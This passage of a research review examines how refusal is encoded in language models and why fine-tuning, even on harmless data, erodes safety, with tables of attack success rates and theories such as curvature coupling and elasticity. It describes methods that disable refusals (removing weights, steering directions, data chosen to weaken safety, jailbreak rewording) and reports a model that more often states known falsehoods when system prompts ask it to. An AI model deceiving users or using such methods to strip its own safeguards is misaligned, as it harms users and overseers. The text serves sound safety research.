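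Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) partly reconcile the two views in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour, including refusing to help with crimes, saying that a question is incomplete and wrongly refusing harmless requests. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet strengthening any of the 11 in Gemma-2-9B raised the refusal rate to at least 92%, both for requests the model should refuse and for harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as whether the model cited the law or said it was confused.

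The cosines are weak evidence of a shared refusal mechanism. Ten of the directions start at the same point, the average for one set of harmless prompts, and each ends at the average for a different set of prompts that call for a refusal. If the harmless average and two of the refusal averages are all equally far apart, the two directions have a cosine of 0.5 whether or not they share a mechanism. The steering results are better evidence. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into simpler features and found a small core common to many kinds of refusal, along with features specific to one or a few kinds.

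Strengthening these directions made the models refuse almost everything, so something else must determine which requests are judged harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal along separate directions. A model can therefore register that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. If fine-tuning breaks only the link between harmfulness and refusal, the model still recognises harm, which would be an example of the readout misalignment described earlier.

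### The dispute over safety subspaces

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether safety has its own subspace, meaning a set of directions in which the weights can move. For five Llama and Qwen models, they subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's and ranked directions by how much the weights had changed along them. They then fine-tuned the chat models on maths problems or on harmful answers.

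The harmful training and the maths training had about the same share of their weight updates in the top directions. If those directions were specific to safety, the harmful training should have moved the weights along them more than the maths training did. Keeping only that share of the update improved maths more than keeping an equally large random part, but it also made the harmful training more effective. Any change along the top directions therefore seems to have a large effect on behaviour.

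Ponkshe and colleagues next trained the models on a mixture of maths and harmful examples and removed the part of the update along these directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did the gain in maths. They also found that, in the chat models, harmful updates overlapped more with maths updates than with safety training run in reverse. They conclude that safety is "highly entangled" with general learning and that defences based on such subspaces face basic limits.

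These results are compatible with a small set of weights that matter only for safety. The difference between a chat model and its base model reflects all of post-training. Most of post-training teaches the model to be a useful assistant, so the largest directions in that difference should be general. The results were similar for models trained only on safe answers, but this training also teaches a base model how to answer questions. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, excluded the weights shared with general ability and examined the rest. Niu and colleagues' null-space method also improved safety through only those directions that general tasks hardly used.

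Ponkshe and colleagues found similar overlap between the activations for maths problems and those for harmful prompts. But two groups can vary along the same main directions and still be easy to separate. For example, two sheets of paper lying flat, one above the other, both extend horizontally but are separated vertically.

Ponkshe and colleagues also measured activations at the last generated token, which may be a poor place to look for signs of harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that these signs are much clearer at the markers that open the assistant's turn. When the researchers inserted these markers partway through an answer, the signs grew clearer the further the answer had gone. The study by Ponkshe and colleagues is strong evidence that the main directions of safety training aren't specific to safety, but it does not rule out a smaller part that is.

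### Whether "shallow" and "concentrated" mean the same thing

The table compares how well two simple pictures explain the main observations.

| Observation | Refusal has its own small part | Refusal relies on shared parts |
|---|---|---|
| Removing about 3% of weights ends most refusals but spares much general ability | Expected | Possible if the shared parts act through a few critical weights |
| Freezing the weights most important for safety gives little protection | Unexpected, unless training can bypass them | Expected |
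| One direction can turn refusal on or off | Expected | Possible if many parts feed into it |
| Several independent directions affect refusal | Possible if the part contains backups | Expected |
| Maths and harmful training use the same main directions | Unexpected, unless the separate part is too small to show up | Expected |

Combining the distributed and localised accounts explains more than either alone. Many shared parts of the network may detect harm, and a narrower set of weights and directions may then trigger a refusal. This is an inference from separate studies, mostly of models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and none of them tested the whole explanation.

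This account would explain why safety is fragile without assuming a shortage of capacity. A narrow link between recognition and refusal would take up little of the network, but a small change could break it.

"Shallow" describes when in an answer safety training has its effect, while "concentrated" describes how much of the network the behaviour depends on. A refusal can be shallow without being concentrated, since even the choice of the first token uses every layer. The reverse is also possible. Orgad and colleagues made a model's refusals deeper by removing less than 0.001% of its weights, after which it went back to refusing even when they had started a harmful answer for it.

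## What fine-tuning on harmless data does to safety

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. In 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Meta's guide to Llama 2 suggested fine-tuning it for specific uses. Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested how fine-tuning by well-meaning customers might affect the safety of these models in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023).

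They trained both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also connected Llama-2-7B-Chat to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations about pictures. Every run made one pass through the data, and the Llama runs updated all the weights using the officially recommended settings. They then tested each model on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the harm rate is the share of answers rated 5.

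| Model | Training data | Harm rate before | Harm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Harm rose in all five cases, though unevenly across topics. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected, possibly because the original safety training covered them less thoroughly. Training on deliberately harmful data did far more damage than training on any of these datasets.

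### Large and small losses from the same data

Results from later experiments with Alpaca range from no loss of safety to compliance with most harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples for five passes through the data. Full fine-tuning on 100 examples took only 25 updates. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, and general knowledge on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing scores about 25%.

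| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: ASR | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B: ASR | Qwen2.5-7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Full fine-tuning did so much general damage to the Llama model that a developer would probably notice. The model's MMLU score fell by 14 points after 100 examples and was close to chance after 5,000. LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000 examples is more worrying, because the MMLU score fell by only 3 points while the attack success rate rose sevenfold. The same LoRA fine-tuning barely affected the Qwen model's safety.

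A model with a perfect safety score can still become unsafe after fine-tuning on harmless data. Guo and colleagues brought the Llama model's attack success rate (ASR) down to zero with 256 extra safety examples. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 85.7%.

### Data, learning rate and number of steps

The language of the training data can change its effect on safety even when the content stays the same. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 harmless question-and-answer pairs in English and translated them into eight other languages. They used LoRA to fine-tune six small models on each version. Before fine-tuning, Gemma-3-1B complied with 30.2% of harmful requests in English. This rose to 65.5% after fine-tuning in English and 76.8% after fine-tuning in Hindi. For Llama-3.2-1B, the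 rate rose from 34.5% to 38.4% after English and 50.5% after Hindi.

Hawkins and colleagues also varied the strength of the update. In practice, LoRA multiplies its addition to the weights by a constant,

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where r is the rank and α is a number the developer chooses. Training in English with α/r = 2 raised Gemma's compliance rate to 44.1%, compared with 65.5% at α/r = 8. The Llama model's rate was 35.0% at the lower setting and 38.4% at the higher one, so the extra strength mattered much less.

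The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, has a similar effect. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Alpaca with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than the official guide recommended, the model's harmfulness generally rose further. They suggest that larger and less stable updates moved the model further from its safety training. This agrees with the quadratic formula for forgetting, in which doubling an update quadruples the damage.

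The number of steps has a less regular effect. The Llama model's ASR under LoRA was far higher after 5,000 examples than after 100. But Qi and colleagues found that further passes through Alpaca did not necessarily increase harm, probably because an overfitted model also gives worse answers to harmful requests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harm generally peaked during the first two of five passes and then declined. Harm may rise mainly while a model is seeing new material. Later passes do not reliably restore safety, however, since Guo and colleagues made five passes in every run and still found harm.

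### The training objective

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each example answer. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared it with five alternatives, using LoRA with the same rank and learning rate throughout:

- **KL-regularized fine-tuning** adds a penalty for moving the model's answer probabilities away from their original values.
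- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** trains on pairs of answers and favours the better one over the worse.
- **Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO)** combines such a comparison with supervised fine-tuning.
- **Conditional fine-tuning** puts a control label, such as one meaning "safe", in front of each prompt.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds a request for some bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model associates the behaviour with being asked for it.

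Researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school maths problems using six methods, then tested it with five kinds of jailbreak, which are harmful requests reworded to get past refusal. After 25,000 to 50,000 training tokens, the attack success rate (ASR) was similar for all six methods. The methods diverged at 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, where ASR rose most steeply for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. At 800,000 tokens, ORPO had a slightly lower ASR than inoculation prompting (8.7% versus 9.3%) but much lower maths accuracy (60.0% versus 73.5%).

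The averages across all training budgets give weaker support for this ranking. ORPO had the lowest average ASR on maths, at 6.8%, but supervised fine-tuning came second at 8.5%. Inoculation prompting averaged 10.1%, and KL-regularized fine-tuning was worst at 11.5%. Every method averaged between 10.8% and 12.4% on engineering, legal and cybersecurity data, with error margins of nearly 2 points.

The comparison also did not fully isolate the effect of the training objective, because Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe answers among the rejected examples for DPO and ORPO, which gave these methods direct information about safety. ORPO's advantage on maths could come partly from this extra data. The study is fair evidence that the methods can diverge as training continues, but it doesn't establish which is safest.

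### Supervised and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the source of the training answers as well as the objective. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers, and a program rewards the correct ones. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with supervised training on reasoning data. The average harm rate rose by about 25 points after supervised training and fell by about 3 after reinforcement learning.

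These averages combine starting models with very different results. The following table pools the published harm rates over all 1,418 test requests. The pooled rates were calculated for this report and reproduce both averages.

| Starting model | Further training | Harm rate before | Harm rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |
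| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement, maths | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement, maths | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | Reinforcement, maths | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | Reinforcement, maths (GRPO algorithm) | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | Reinforcement, maths (REINFORCE++ algorithm) | 59.8% | 39.4% |

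The average fall in harmfulness came entirely from a base model for maths, which gave harmful answers to most requests before the new training. In all three runs that started from a chat model, reinforcement learning made the model slightly less safe. The 32-billion-parameter model's safety fell by only 4 points with reinforcement learning, compared with 15 and 34 points in the two supervised runs. Other groups built the two supervised models from different data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

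Cho and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the smaller loss. Suppose the model can give several kinds of answer r to a request x, each with a probability g(r) of earning the reward. The training maximises reward but subtracts a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. The best new probabilities are then

p_new(r | x) ∝ p_old(r | x) · e^(g(r)/β).

Training therefore makes successful answers more likely. If success is unrelated to safety, the share of safe answers stays the same. For example, suppose half of the answers are safe and half are successful, independently of each other. If training makes every successful answer twice as likely relative to the unsuccessful ones, two thirds of the answers become successful, but half of all answers are still safe.

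This proof treats each request separately, assuming that the model can change its answers to maths problems without changing its other answers. In a real network, both depend on shared weights, and the proof leaves out the resulting interference. The small increases in the chat models are consistent with some interference.

### Released models and laboratory reports

Released models provide evidence from outside controlled experiments, but they differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, tested 32 open models from 13 families. Their results link weaker safety to some kinds of post-training, especially distillation, in which a model trains on the answers of a stronger one. DeepSeek distilled the reasoning of its R1 model into several smaller models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model. When Li and colleagues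 followed harmful requests with text that encouraged compliance, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had an ASR of 7.9% and the distilled Llama model had an ASR of 58.6%.

The pattern was not uniform, since distillation seemed to make two Qwen models safer with the same kind of added text. Some of the distilled models started from base models, which had little safety training to lose. The Llama comparison is more informative because the distilled model started from a chat model. But it is a single case with manipulated requests, and it is not an exact before and after because DeepSeek started from a later version than the one compared, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

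Developers sometimes report that a new model is less safe than its predecessors in some respect. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model) that asked it to state things it knew to be false. This is a real regression in safety behaviour, but the finding does not show that capability training caused it. The stage-by-stage scores for Olmo 3 Instruct 7B come closer to showing this, since its safety score fell by 2.3 points during reinforcement learning, but that stage changed several things at once.

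Outside researchers can't easily investigate these regressions. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depend on Anthropic's internal tests or on settings unavailable to the public. Comparing a developer's successive reports can also mislead. OpenAI says in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 that the scores for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ from those published at launch. OpenAI had also introduced harder test conversations because its older ones had become "relatively saturated". When nearly every model scores close to perfect, a test may not show a decline on harder requests.

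### Broken answers and unreliable judges

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to answer at all. For example, after multiple-choice training, some models answered safety questions with single letters, and the automatic judge often rated these answers unsafe.

The effect on the measured harm rate depends on three quantities. Let q be the share of answers that are broken, u the share of broken answers that the judge calls unsafe, and h the harm rate among the remaining answers. Then

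measured harm rate = (1 − q)h + qu.

Suppose h stays at 5% while 60% of the answers become broken. If the judge calls half of the broken answers unsafe, the measured rate rises to 32%, although the model's intelligible answers are as safe as before. If the judge calls them all safe, the rate falls to 2%. Broken answers can also hide erosion. If h rises to 20% but 80% of the answers are broken and the judge calls those safe, the measured rate is only 4%.

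Fine-tuning may have made Qwen3-0.6B worse at answering requests rather than safer. In the English-language runs of Hawkins and colleagues, the model's compliance with harmful requests fell from 83.2% to 69.8% after fine-tuning, but it also complied less often with harmless requests.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of the answers to safety questions. Perplexity is high when a language model predicts the text poorly. In their experiments, Qwen-3-4B's measured harm rate rose along with perplexity. Another option is to put the safety questions in the format of the new task. For example, a model trained to pick letters would choose between safe and unsafe options.

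Reasoning models raise a different scoring problem. Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was unsafe. They tested ten models that can answer with or without a reasoning stage, and gave detailed scores for four of them on one set of harmful requests. On average, 9.3% of the four models' responses were unsafe without reasoning and 16.3% with it, or 10.8% with reasoning if only the final answer is counted. The distilled Llama model also writes out its reasoning, so this scoring rule may explain part of its high ASR.

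The choice of test can reverse a conclusion about safety even when the model's answers are coherent. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B's safety score improved on SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of risk, but declined on a set of requests filtered for clearly harmful intent. A developer who ran only one of these tests would draw the wrong conclusion about the other kind of request.

Testing in only one language can be just as misleading. After Hawkins and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before, but an English test would have missed this. Part of the increase could come from the model getting better at Portuguese, since compliance in other languages usually started lower than in English. The increase still matters to users because the model now answers harmful requests that it previously didn't.

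Some loss of safety remains after allowing for these problems, but on narrow tasks it is often small. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four models on each of four maths, science and reading tasks with checkable answers, and selected the most accurate version in each of the 16 cases. The measured harm rate rose in 11 cases and fell in five. It rose by more than 3 percentage points in three cases, all after training on one-letter or yes/no answers. The other eight increases ranged from 0.2 to 2.7 points. The smallest was about four more harmful answers out of 1,840, which could easily be chance.

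Broken answers probably cannot explain the larger losses on general instructions. Models learn to write ordinary prose from Alpaca and Dolly, and the Llama model that reached an ASR of 44.8% after LoRA training still scored 65.3% on MMLU. Yet when Vishnubhotla and colleagues used LoRA to train the same model on 12,750 Alpaca examples, its harm rate generally fell over the five passes through the data. The two studies used different training settings, harmful requests and judges, and any of these could explain the difference in results. Harmless fine-tuning can therefore cause a serious loss of safety in a model that remains useful, but the loss measured in one setup does not reliably predict the loss in another.

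## Why updates for unrelated tasks reach safety behaviours

Harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusal, although simple geometry suggests that it rarely should. A chat model has billions of weights, and if refusal is sensitive to changes in only a few directions, an update for an unrelated task should barely move the weights in those directions.

Suppose a model has n weights and d sensitive directions, and the update points in a random direction. On average, each direction receives 1/n of the update's squared length, so the sensitive directions together receive a share of

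d/n.

For a billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, this share is one millionth. Suppose the safety loss, which is the model's loss on safe answers to harmful requests, has curvature 100 in the sensitive directions and none elsewhere. An update of length 0.1 then raises the loss by 0.5 if it lies entirely within those directions, but by about 0.0000005 if its direction is random.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) use this estimate in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* as a baseline that real fine-tuning violates. The baseline depends heavily on d. As evidence that few directions matter, they cite Wei and colleagues' finding that about 3% of the weights are critical for refusal. In a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 210 million, and a random update would put 3% of its squared length there. Fine-tuning updates are also far from random, and theories of safety erosion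 differ mainly on what steers the updates towards the sensitive directions.

### Curvature coupling

Springer and colleagues propose that fine-tuning starts out harmless and then bends towards the sensitive directions. Their alignment instability condition has three parts:

- *Low-rank sensitivity:* nearly all the curvature of the safety loss, which they measure with the Fisher information matrix F, lies in d directions.
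- *Initial orthogonality:* the fine-tuning gradient g has almost no component in those directions at the start. In symbols, ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the sensitive directions.
- *Curvature coupling:* as the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. In symbols, ‖F^½ P H_new g‖ ≥ γ, where H_new is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss and H_new g is the rate at which the gradient changes along its own direction.

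They treat training as a smooth path that always follows the gradient downhill. Time t on this path is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Early in training, the change in the weights is

Δθ ≈ −t g + (t²/2) H_new g.

The first term adds almost nothing in the sensitive directions, because the initial gradient hardly points there. The second term comes from the turning of the gradient. It makes the drift in the sensitive directions, weighted by their curvature, at least about γt²/2. The safety loss rises by half the square of this drift:

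ΔL ≈ ½(γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8.

This is the quartic law. Doubling the early training time multiplies the drift by 4 and the loss by 16.

A network with two weights, a and b, shows the effect. Let the safety loss be 50a², so that safety is sensitive only to a, and let the loss on the new task near the starting point (0, 0) be −b − ab. Raising b helps the new task from the start, but raising a helps only when b is above zero. Training therefore moves b first and then a, with b ≈ t and a ≈ t²/2 after a short training time t. The safety loss rises about sixteenfold when t doubles, from 0.00125 at t = 0.1 to 0.020 at t = 0.2.

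If the initial gradient has a sizeable component in the sensitive directions, the drift grows in proportion to t and the loss in proportion to t², so doubling the training time only quadruples the loss. The earlier two-weight example of forgetting behaves this way because training on task B moves both weights from the first step.

### Gaps in the proof and the tests

The quartic law holds at most for a limited stretch of training. At the start, any small overlap left in the initial gradient outweighs the effect of curvature, since t is larger than t² when t is small. Later, the approximation for Δθ breaks down. The theorem assumes that coupling exists and does not show how long the law holds in a real model.

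The proof also has a gap. It approximates the safety loss by its curvature at the starting point, with an error that can be as large as t³. For small t, that is larger than the t⁴ term the proof needs to preserve. A counterexample constructed for this report changes the safety loss in the two-weight network to 50(a − b²/2)². All three conditions still hold, with the same curvature and coupling at the start, but the safety loss grows only as about 0.8t⁸ because training happens to follow a curved valley of low safety loss. An appendix by Springer and colleagues allows the sensitive directions to rotate, provided the coupling outweighs the rotation, but it keeps the same error term.

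The two versions of the network are also relevant to the claim by Springer and colleagues that null-space projection gives only temporary protection. With the original safety loss, removing the a component from every update keeps a at zero, and the safety loss does not rise. With the curved valley, the same defence keeps a at zero while b grows, and the safety loss rises by 12.5t⁴, far more than with no defence. Fixed protection therefore fails when the sensitive directions rotate during training, but curvature coupling alone does not make it fail.

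The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B chat models and seven datasets. An automatic judge scored answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Qwen: full | Llama: full | Qwen: LoRA | Llama: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
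| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

To test whether sensitivity is low-rank, Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe answers, after compressing the gradient of each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues fell off sharply, but some of this decline is automatic, because F can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues if each answer supplies one gradient.

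They then computed an overlap score,

OS = uᵀFu,

where u is the compressed change in a weight matrix after fine-tuning. Under full fine-tuning, the score was clearly higher for bad advice and openly harmful data than for ordinary data. It tracked the degree of harm less well. Full fine-tuning on maths took the Qwen model to 3.42, not far below the 3.86 from bad medical advice, although the ordinary datasets had much lower overlap. The Alpaca examples chosen to weaken safety did not stand out from ordinary data either.

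Under LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harm. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which would make a score based on the original model unreliable. They also suggest that LoRA may strengthen curvature coupling, which the score does not measure. The score depends only on the finished update, so it is the same whether the weights moved in the sensitive directions from the start or curved into them later. The researchers did not measure γ, which would have taken too much computation, or track whether the loss grew as t⁴.

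The Llama results under LoRA also count against the view that such damage is inevitable. Llama's harm score was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after training on either maths or dialogue summaries. The condition might not hold in those runs, but checking that would require a measurement of γ.

Springer and colleagues argue that the quartic law explains why safety can fail suddenly. The law fits runs in which a model stays stable for several steps and then fails quickly. They also cite sharp drops within the first five steps, which direct overlap explains more easily because t⁴ growth starts slowly. But a sudden failure is weak evidence for any growth law, because a model that only slightly prefers refusing can switch to complying after a small, smooth change.

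### Conflict and overlap from the start

Opposing gradients for the new task and for safety are the simplest explanation, but they don't fully explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Yi, Li et al., 2025) measured the cosine between the two gradients as the share of harmful examples in the fine-tuning data increased. It was 0.02 with no harmful examples, −0.05 with 25% and −0.16 when all the examples were harmful. On harmless data, the gradients were nearly perpendicular, and an update for the new task would, if anything, slightly help safety. Direct conflict alone should therefore leave refusal intact after fine-tuning on such data.

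Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, found the opposite when they trained Llama 2 on Alpaca. They compared the task update with the direction that makes harmful answers more likely and safe answers less likely. The cosine between the two was above 0.3 in many layers and at many stages of training. In those layers, about 9% of the update's squared length lay along that one direction, far more than would be expected by chance.

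The choice of data may explain much of the disagreement. Yi and colleagues mostly used a sentiment dataset, which trains the model to label short texts. Alpaca trains a model to answer requests helpfully, and a harmful answer has the same form as a helpful one. Wu and colleagues found that the loss on harmful answers fell during Alpaca training. Their safety direction included harmful answers as well as safe ones, so it would reflect this change directly.

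An overall cosine can also hide conflict within parts of a model. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) therefore measures it separately for each attention head as

O = (1 − cos θ)/2,

which is 0 for gradients that agree, ½ for perpendicular ones and 1 for opposed ones. But if conflict in some heads cancels agreement in others, a small step still leaves the safety loss unchanged to a first approximation. Local conflict matters mainly for larger updates, or for particular harmful requests within the average.

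Even a cosine of exactly zero would not establish initial orthogonality. The safety gradient is only one direction, and it vanishes at a minimum of the safety loss, while there can be thousands of sensitive directions. The measurement by Yi and colleagues is therefore evidence against direct conflict on their harmless data, but we can infer little from it about overlap.

In small image networks, Peng and colleagues found that updates for a new task concentrated in the sharpest directions of the old task's loss throughout the first 80 steps. Estimates based on the old task's gradient alone captured little of the forgetting, or even predicted an improvement, while estimates that also included the curvature captured its early rise well. When both tasks used images, the updates' alignment with these sharp directions also grew in the early steps, as curvature coupling would predict, but it did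 not start near zero, so initial orthogonality did not hold.

In *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (2026), Hidekel and Raviv show how far plain overlap can go as an explanation. They approximate a network as linear in its weights and predict the change in its old outputs before any new training begins:

Δf_A = −K_AB(K_BB + λI)⁻¹ r_B.

Here r_B is the network's current error on the new task, K_AB measures how strongly training on each new example affects each old output, K_BB measures the same effect among the new examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on changing the weights. Suppose training changes only the last layer, the old input has features (1, 0), and the new input has features (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of these features is 0.6. With no penalty, training that raises the output for the new input by 1 also raises the output for the old input by 0.6.

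Predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity above 0.99 in small image networks, and one to six output patterns accounted for 50% to 90% of the forgetting. The formula is exact when only the last layer learns, and approximate for LoRA or full fine-tuning. Hidekel and Raviv did not test safety, but their result shows that forgetting can be concentrated in a few directions even when the network's features do not change during training.

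Initial orthogonality is also doubtful if the sensitive directions serve general abilities. Ponkshe and colleagues found that changes along the main directions of safety training strengthened both useful and harmful learning. An update for maths would then be likely to use those directions from the start. *LSSF*, however, reports a small safety subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is isolated from general capabilities. The two studies extract their directions differently, and neither defines them by curvature, so they do not settle whether the condition of Springer and colleagues holds.

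### Similarity between safety data and new data

Fine-tuning might also do more damage when the new data resemble the original safety data. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* tests this by safety-training the base version of Llama-2-7B on different sets of 1,000 or 5,000 examples. For each later task, the set contained the safety examples whose internal representations were most similar to the task data, the least similar examples, or a random selection. After fine-tuning on the task, models trained on the most similar safety data had harm rates up to 10.33 percentage points higher than models trained on the least similar data.

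The proposed reason is that safety training on a narrow set of examples is easy to overfit and then lose. Selecting safety examples for their similarity to one task may also make them less varied, so a competing explanation is that the model learned the safety behaviour only weakly in the first place. The same study found that uniform fine-tuning data were unusually damaging. Llama-2-7B-Chat reached a harm rate of 56.3% after training on 100 Alpaca examples from a cluster of list-style requests, compared with 40.7% after training on 100 examples selected for their resemblance to harmful data. The damage therefore depends on more than how similar the new data are to the safety data.

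Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, give a mathematical version of the idea. They consider fine-tuning with safety examples mixed in at weight λ. The safety gap, meaning the excess loss on the original safety data, has an upper bound that falls as λ rises and as the added safety examples come to resemble the original ones. The capability gap, the excess loss on the new task, is at most

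λ Σ_x D_s(x) · KL(μ_s(x) ‖ μ_f(x)).

The sum covers only requests x that occur in both datasets. D_s(x) is the frequency of x in the added safety data, and μ_s(x) and μ_f(x) are the answers to x in the safety data and the new data. The two goals conflict when the datasets give different answers to the same request. If the datasets share no requests, the bound is zero and the model can learn the new task perfectly alongside the safety examples.

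A second pair of bounds covers fine-tuning that keeps the weights within a distance r of the original model. The safety gap can grow by at most Lr, where L is the maximum rate at which the safety loss changes in that region. The possible improvement on the new task depends on the gradient and curvature of that task's loss at the original model.

These are upper bounds, so they limit the damage but don't prove that any must occur. The first pair also assumes that the model can produce the right answers for every dataset, which rules out a shortage of capacity. In the experiments, Llama-2-7B first learned to follow general instructions, which stood in for safety data. Learning to edit code afterwards came with a smaller capability gap than learning more general instructions, as the bound suggests, but the tests did not involve refusal.

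Data similarity cannot explain all forgetting. Peng and colleagues found this alignment even between image and text tasks, and it persisted when they randomly rotated the new inputs to remove hidden similarities. In simplified linear networks, it grew with depth even though the data stayed the same.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuning lets a model drift back towards its pre-training. They call this tendency elasticity. Their argument treats learning as compression, because a model that gives a text probability p can encode it in about −log₂ p bits. They represent possible answers as a branching tree of tokens and assume that a finite model can learn only its upper levels. At each branch, the model's probability is an average over all its training data,

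p = (p₁|D₁| + p₂|D₂| + p₃|D₃|)/(|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|),

where D₁ is the pre-training data, D₂ the safety data and D₃ a small new dataset, and |D| is the size of a dataset. As D₃ grows, compression of the safety data worsens faster than compression of the pre-training data by a factor of about |D₁|/|D₂|. For SK Telecom's A.X K2, that factor would be about 100,000. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to springs in series: the same force stretches a weak spring further than a stiff one.

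The formula ignores the order of training and treats all the data as if the model had learned them together. Suppose a million pre-training tokens at some branch give refusal a probability of 10%, and a thousand safety tokens give it 100%. The weighted average is only 10.1%, so the formula implies that safety training would hardly have worked. The proof also assumes a particular distribution of probability over the tree, and Ji and colleagues name this assumption as its main limitation.

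In one experiment, models were saved at successive stages of fine-tuning, and each was then trained on answers from an earlier or later stage. Training on earlier answers gave a lower training loss than training on later ones in all 27 comparisons, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. In another experiment, models were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safety training started out safer but lost safety faster before levelling off. The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pre-training.

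These results are consistent with elasticity, but the unsafe data directly trained the models to be less safe, and a model that starts out safer can lose more safety. The experiments therefore do not show that training on harmless data would move a model back towards its pre-trained behaviour.

### Telling the theories apart

None of these theories depends on capacity being scarce. Elasticity comes closest, because its proof uses a finite model, but the effect comes from the relative sizes of the datasets. A simple shortage of capacity would also predict a slower fall in larger models, rather than a faster one.

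| Theory | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Curvature coupling | The safety loss rises about sixteenfold when early training time doubles |
| Direct overlap | The safety loss rises about fourfold instead |
| Data similarity | Less similar data do less damage, even with updates of the same length and safety data of equal variety |
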